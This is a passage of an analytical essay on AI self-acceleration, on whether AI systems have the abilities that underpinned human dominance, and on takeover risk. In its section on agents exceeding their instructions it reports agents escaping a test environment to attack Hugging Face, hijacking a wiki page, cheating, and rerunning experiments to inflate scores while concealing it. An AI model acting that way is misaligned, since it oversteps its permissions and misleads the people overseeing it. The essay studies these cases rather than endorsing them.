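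The situation may have changed in those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant only that AI now helps with much of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for both AI assistance and a process that speeds itself up. An internal index is better evidence of a speed-up than a remark in an interview, but the October figures don't cover what happened afterwards.

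### Which predictions the figures support

Christiano's prediction fits the record best so far. AI systems became useful well before they could do most human work, and their time horizons grew from minutes to more than a day without one enormous leap. Yudkowsky's argument has lost some support, because models have passed through a wide range of abilities without crossing a threshold like the one he infers from the gap between humans and chimpanzees. But the threshold could still lie ahead, since steady progress so far is consistent with that too.

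Pope expected AI's contribution to research to steepen the trend, and this seems to have happened at Anthropic earlier than he suggested, since Claude was doing only about a quarter of the company's research work end to end by August 2026. Progress has also been uneven, as he predicted. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found in August that people and AI were discovering security flaws much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster, with no dramatic change in optimisation. The mathematics finding is probably out of date, because Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

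Some evidence also supports Vinding. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's AI improved only about twice as fast. The staff may have overestimated the benefit, but the difference could also arise because experiments, computing power or other people's decisions held them back. However, METR looked for a bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration in the next year and didn't find one.

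We can't predict from a doubling of Anthropic's pace whether it will keep accelerating. A further rise to four and then eight times the old rate would mean runaway feedback, while a rise to only 2.3 and then 2.4 times would mean something else had become the limit.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The clearest test would hold the number of researchers and the amount of computing power constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI speeding up its own progress without growth in such outside inputs. If a company kept both fixed and its AI agents made three equal improvements in six, four and then three months, Vinding would be wrong about how soon hardware becomes the limit. If the improvements took six, eight and then eleven months, the feedback would be too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

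In practice, companies keep buying more chips, so researchers have to estimate how much each input contributes. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measured progress by growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently developers use it. METR asked forecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was over some two-year period before 2029. If effective compute normally grew tenfold a year, it would rise 100-fold in two years. A threefold acceleration would fit six years of growth into those two years, for a million-fold rise.

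Researchers could distinguish Yudkowsky's view from Pope's by testing successive internal models on many unrelated skills, including ones that are hard to score. A sudden gain in nearly all of them, without new training data for each, would support Yudkowsky, while gains mainly where developers or AI systems had added data would support Pope. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how well its models predict text after their initial training and asked other companies to do the same. That measure won't run out of hard questions as quickly as a benchmark does, but it doesn't show whether a model has gained a dangerous skill.

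Christiano's test of world output would eventually show whether he or Yudkowsky was right, but probably too late to be a warning. Measurements inside the companies would give earlier warning if outsiders could check them. OpenAI wants governments to require laboratories to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. McCandlish defends Anthropic's redactions, arguing that publishing what drives its speed-up could help other companies go faster, which would leave everyone less time.

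## Whether AI systems have the abilities that secured human dominance

Fast progress in AI threatens human dominance only if AI systems are gaining the abilities that produced it. According to the cognitive and cultural niche theories, these are mainly causal reasoning, cooperation, hands that can carry out a plan, and the ability to build on what others know. To take humans' place, AI systems would also need to be able to keep running without human help and have a reason to take control.

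### Using and making software

AI agents can operate most of the software that people use. Pachocki writes that current models use computers through graphical interfaces, as people do, and collaborate with people and with one another. The benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests agents on real jobs done by typing commands. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 out of 100 working alone and 91.9 when it could pass parts of the work to other agents (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

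Agents also make software tools. AI Central's *Self-Improvement* describes a project by the developer Theo Browne, who had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite a compiler, a program that checks code and translates it into another form. The new version has 1.3 million lines, passes all 181,711 tests carried over from the original, and runs 1.61 times as fast on real code. The rewrite took two weeks and cost about $24,000, and Browne never read the code. An earlier attempt with OpenAI's Codex cost more than $420,000 and got about 84 percent of the way.

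A compiler is a tool for making other tools, and no animal makes anything like it. But Browne chose the project, and the original compiler came with tests that showed exactly what still didn't work. People who invent something new rarely have such complete tests.

### Handling physical objects

There is much less evidence on robots. According to Kahn, AI models increasingly command robots in warehouses, factories and scientific laboratories. In October 2026 Scale Labs released an open collection of more than 40,000 robot demonstrations and a model built on it. If each demonstration lasted a minute, the collection would last about 670 hours, roughly as long as a toddler is awake in two months. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but text rarely records physical details such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Companies may have larger private collections,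 and the size of a collection doesn't show how well the robots work.

Machines can be extremely precise when the job is always the same. AI Central also describes a company called Atomic Machines, which links 13 automated machines to build tiny devices from design files, with details a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Its first product is an electrical switch for AI data centres, which AI helped to design. Biologists distinguish between stereotyped and flexible tool use in animals, and a production line like this more closely resembles the stereotyped kind. A flexible robot could walk into an unfamiliar building, find out why a pump was leaking, and fix it with whatever tools and parts were there.

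AI systems can partly make up for clumsy robots by having people do physical work for them. Unlike a whale, an AI agent with a bank account can pay an electrician. Clumsy robots therefore limit AI systems' independence more than their potential influence.

### A test of new uses for old tools

Choosing a tool depends partly on reasoning, so researchers can test this ability without a robot. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, described problems in which the usual tool was missing. For example, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve and can choose between a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. The lid is most closely associated with coffee, but the plant pot would protect the person's hand.

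The 42 children, aged three to seven, picked the useful object 85.2 percent of the time, and the 30 adults picked it 95.7 percent of the time. Both groups could also identify which objects usually go together. The language models, which included GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, were almost as good as people at identifying which objects go together, but they were much worse at picking the useful object and tended to pick the lid instead.

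In related experiments, children played with a virtual machine that lit up when they put the right block or combination of blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out how the machine behaved by trying the blocks. Language models struggled even when the researchers described to them what the children had seen. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough to invent tools, because invention depends on discovering causes in the world.

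These models are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. Agents have since found unfamiliar causes of problems, at least inside computers. In a study of AI research, an agent found that four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and it fixed the problem without help. A fair repeat of the coffee test would need new objects, since models may have learned the old answers from the published paper. Having a robot use the chosen object would also help, because picking a plant pot from a list is easier than using it to hold hot coffee.

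### Mathematical proof

AI systems' mathematical results in 2026 leave little doubt that they can reason. Early in the year, Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Claude Fable 5 later solved 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In November, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. No one had written a proof before, so Claude could not have copied one.

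Mathematics, however, is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, which gives developers a clear training signal and gives agents a way to find their own mistakes. Pachocki acknowledges that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Hunters also got quick feedback when an armadillo did or didn't come out of its burrow, but much of what made humans dominant, such as farming, took years to show whether it worked.

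### Inventing a training method

AI research is a good test of invention because companies want agents to do it and success would speed up further progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method of training language models that would beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had already found such a method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither of the tested models had seen their paper.

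Each agent got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip used for AI, equivalent to about four months on a single chip. The agents had no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved only 15 percent. Sol also seemed to have got this small gain by copying methods it already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

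Newer models had probably been trained on the human paper, so the test could no longer show whether they could invent the method, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The difficulty was therefore partly in getting an idea to work, not just in having it.

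### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had worked on those papers to grade the results. One question was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Because neither paper was public when the experiments began, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

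Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for running AI models, and time on powerful chips. On a scale of 1 to 6, the reviewers gave its papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. A second system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, apart from a software fault that people had to fix. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled those of the human researchers. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

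The agents also handled criticism badly. AI reviewers pointed out to them many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly added caveats to their claims and kept going, when a good researcher might have started again with better data. One agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question for months, called that conclusion a huge leap.

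Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that its core team is known for a particular view of superintelligence, which could have influenced the team's choices. The team wants to include people who disagree in future tests. More capable models have also come out since.

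Agents did better in other work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that agents had developed a training method for reducing faults such as deception and flattery that outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition program as fast as possible. Earlier models had mostly adjusted settings, while Fable introduced new ideas.

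Epoch AI's agents also had a score to improve, so having a score is not always enough for agents to invent. The quality of the feedback may explain the difference between the two cases. The image-recognition program trains so quickly that the testers could run each solution 200 times. Epoch AI's experiments took a lot of computing power, and chance affected the results enough to make a useless method look good. People who prepare manioc face a similar problem and get around it by keeping to tradition. Agents would need an equivalent of that tradition, or enough computing power to repeat every experiment many times.

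### Reliability and sight

AI systems that prove famous theorems still fail at some easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), has 544 questions that are simple for people. One is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

The best five of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right on all four tries, which included close variants of a question. Much of this drop is expected from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will be right four times in a row about 89 percent of the time (0.97<sup>4</sup>). Over 100 steps, the same model would get everything right only about 5 percent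 of the time. Agents can still finish long tasks because they notice and correct many of their mistakes.

Taking the majority answer from several tries can also make a system more reliable. If the mistakes were independent, the majority answer from three tries by the same model would be right 99.7 percent of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the majority can be wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers on the exam, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. That weakness is serious for a robot looking for a leaking pump, but less so for an agent that reads computer code.

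Kelly and colleagues chose questions where failure would be surprising, so the exam isn't a fair sample of everyday work. Humans also didn't need to be reliable as individuals to become dominant, as long as enough people noticed errors and kept the practices that worked.

### Copies, teams and memory

AI systems can share knowledge in a way that no animal ever has. A human apprentice needs years to learn what a master knows, and usually learns it imperfectly. A trained model stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that a computer can copy exactly, so its skills can be preserved as long as someone keeps the file.

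AI systems, like people, learn imperfectly from documents. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 had the full text of the human paper but couldn't reproduce its result. An AI system can pass on a discovery perfectly only if the discovery gets into weights that others then copy, which normally requires more training. Otherwise it has to record the discovery in notes, as people do.

Notes help only if the next reader acts on them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents kept a running research log and could give work to other agents, but over the six days they drifted away from their written instructions, ignoring rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews, and how many pages the paper could have. Human apprentices also break rules, but they can remember the consequences days later without looking them up.

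Agents already work in large groups, as they did on the Navier–Stokes problem, and models have begun to train other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes Sol doing this in response to a fairly vague request. This is closer to teaching than to copying, because Luna is smaller and couldn't take over Sol's weights directly.

Open-ended culture also requires continued improvement. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) tested this by having models propose ideas for training AI, running them automatically and using the results to guide the next round. Within ten rounds, the search scored 69.4 percent on one task, compared with 48.0 percent for a standard method. On another, it cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. But the ideas usually stopped improving early.

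A second approach in the same experiment rewarded the model for proposing ideas that worked. Its average idea improved, but its best ideas did not, because the model increasingly proposed similar, simple ones. In Henrich's model of cultural evolution, a group that lost its variation this way would stop improving. The experiment dates from January 2026, and newer models may do better. Companies could also mix models from different developers or train agents to disagree.

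A good test of whether AI can have a culture like ours would be to run a long chain of agent teams, each starting with only what the previous team left behind. If the fiftieth team still made new kinds of improvements without people choosing the problems or cleaning up the notes, the comparison with human culture would be strong.

### Models as cultural technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in a 2025 article in *Science* that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use information that other people have gathered. They consider it misleading to think of the models as intelligent agents. On this view, a model could contain more knowledge than any scholar, as a library does, without being able to decide to take over.

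Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, had made a similar argument about the models of 2023. They contrasted imitation, which passes on what others know, with innovation, which gets new knowledge from contact with the world. They thought language models were very good at imitation.

This is a good description of a model that answers questions from what it has read. It fits agents less well, because they can run experiments, see the results and change their plans. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the agents' training method that beat the researchers' ideas both added to human knowledge, which refutes the claim that large models can only reorganise what people already know. Defenders of the cultural view can reply that people chose the problems and built the tests, and that the models started from centuries of human mathematics. But human inventors also start from what their culture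 has given them.

A large model can be both a cultural technology and part of an agent, depending on how people use it. If the cultural view held by Farrell and his colleagues is right, takeover by a scheming machine is less likely, but people could still gradually lose influence to institutions that run on AI. Markets and bureaucracies have taken a great deal of control away from particular groups of people, even though they have no minds.

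### Chips, power and legal authority

AI systems depend on people for almost everything physical. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. One company in Taiwan makes most of the chips. People also mine the metals, run the power grid, and replace the pumps and cables that fail in data centres.

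To survive on their own, AI systems would need robots that could do thousands of different repairs and also make new robots. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and 5 percent fail each year, a rate invented for illustration. Workers would have to replace about 14 a day. If they walked out, about 90 percent of the chips would still work after two years, but a broken cooling system or a power cut would probably have stopped the data centre long before then.

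AI systems also depend on people legally, because they can't own property or sign contracts in their own name. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, every company director has to be a natural person. An AI agent can spend money only through an account that belongs to a person or an organisation, and the owner can close it. But requiring a human director does little to limit an agent in practice if the director approves whatever it recommends.

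Depending on others doesn't rule out controlling them. Humans would starve without the crops they grow, and kings ruled the peasants who fed them. AI systems could likewise dominate the people they depend on if they can direct them, for example by paying, threatening or persuading them. Their dependence protects people only if people can refuse to help and are willing to do so together.

There is some evidence that people can still stop AI systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring. Switching off AI everywhere would be much harder, particularly once hospitals and banks depend on it.

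### Work and decisions that people delegate

OpenAI reported that in October 2026 each of its researchers ran AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). At busy times, two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once.

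The agents' success rate varies widely by task. OpenAI estimates that they succeed without help at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involve starting one, and 25 percent of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, success rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. Some of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

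People still make most of the important decisions at OpenAI. They set priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a model, and they rarely delegate high-level planning. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers in the same area said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

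Anthropic says it has gone further. In June 2026 it said that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder. That figure is hard to interpret, because a person might make three decisions out of 100 and still determine what the other 97 were for. The figure is more worrying if the person makes those three by choosing from options the AI has written.

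How hard it would be to take work back is probably a better measure of dependence than how much has been delegated. OpenAI asked its researchers, who can still work without AI agents, what they would give up to keep them for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

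The second species argument also depends on AI systems that would use their abilities against people's wishes. Developers have reported several cases of agents doing more than they were asked. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Kahn reports that another group took over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. OpenAI says in GPT-5.6 Sol's system card, the safety report published with the model, that the model sometimes cheats on tasks.

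In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for the same behaviour and found almost the opposite. Their agents began with exciting claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. The agents also left more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent, although they could see how much remained and had been told to use it. This doesn't fit instrumental convergence, which would suggest that agents gather extra resources.

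The incidents show that agents may ignore limits when doing so helps with an assigned task, but not that they pursue control for its own sake or keep a plan of their own from one task to the next. This is only partly reassuring, since Russell's coffee-fetching robot needs no long-term plan to be dangerous, and developers are trying to make agents more persistent. Pachocki also warns that an agent trained to do harm would probably go further than its operator intended. A person would then have supplied the hostile goal but might not be able to limit what followed.

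### What would count as matching humans

For each ability, the table summarizes the evidence as of late 2026 and gives a result that would show machines had caught up with people.

| Ability | Present state | What would show that machines match humans |
|---|---|---|
| Using and making software | Very strong when tests define success | Agents identify a need that nobody has described, then build and maintain a tool that people choose to use |
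| Handling physical objects | Precise in fixed settings; little evidence of general skill | Robots do varied repairs in unfamiliar buildings as well as tradespeople |
| Finding new uses for tools | Weak in the models of 2023, which are now obsolete | Models choose well among new objects, and robots use those objects successfully |
| Reasoning | Beyond nearly all people in mathematics | Equal skill where answers are slow, costly or uncertain |
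| Inventing | Strong with fast, cheap feedback; poor in two tests of AI research | Experts regularly accept agents' answers to open questions, without knowing who wrote them |
| Reliability and sight | 96 to 98 percent on easy questions; most errors involve pictures | Consistent success on new visual questions at the rate of careful people |
| Sharing knowledge | Exact for copied weights, imperfect for documents | Agents reliably reproduce one another's discoveries from notes alone |
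| Accumulating knowledge | Fast early gains that tend to level off | Dozens of successive teams keep finding new kinds of improvement without human help |
| Independence | People supply chips, power, repairs and legal authority | Machines run and replace their own hardware for years after people stop helping |
| Making decisions | People still set priorities, with growing help from AI | Agents choose long-term directions, and the results are as good as when people choose |
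| Pursuing goals | Agents sometimes exceed their instructions while doing assigned tasks | Agents pursue one aim for months across different tasks, although nobody assigned it |
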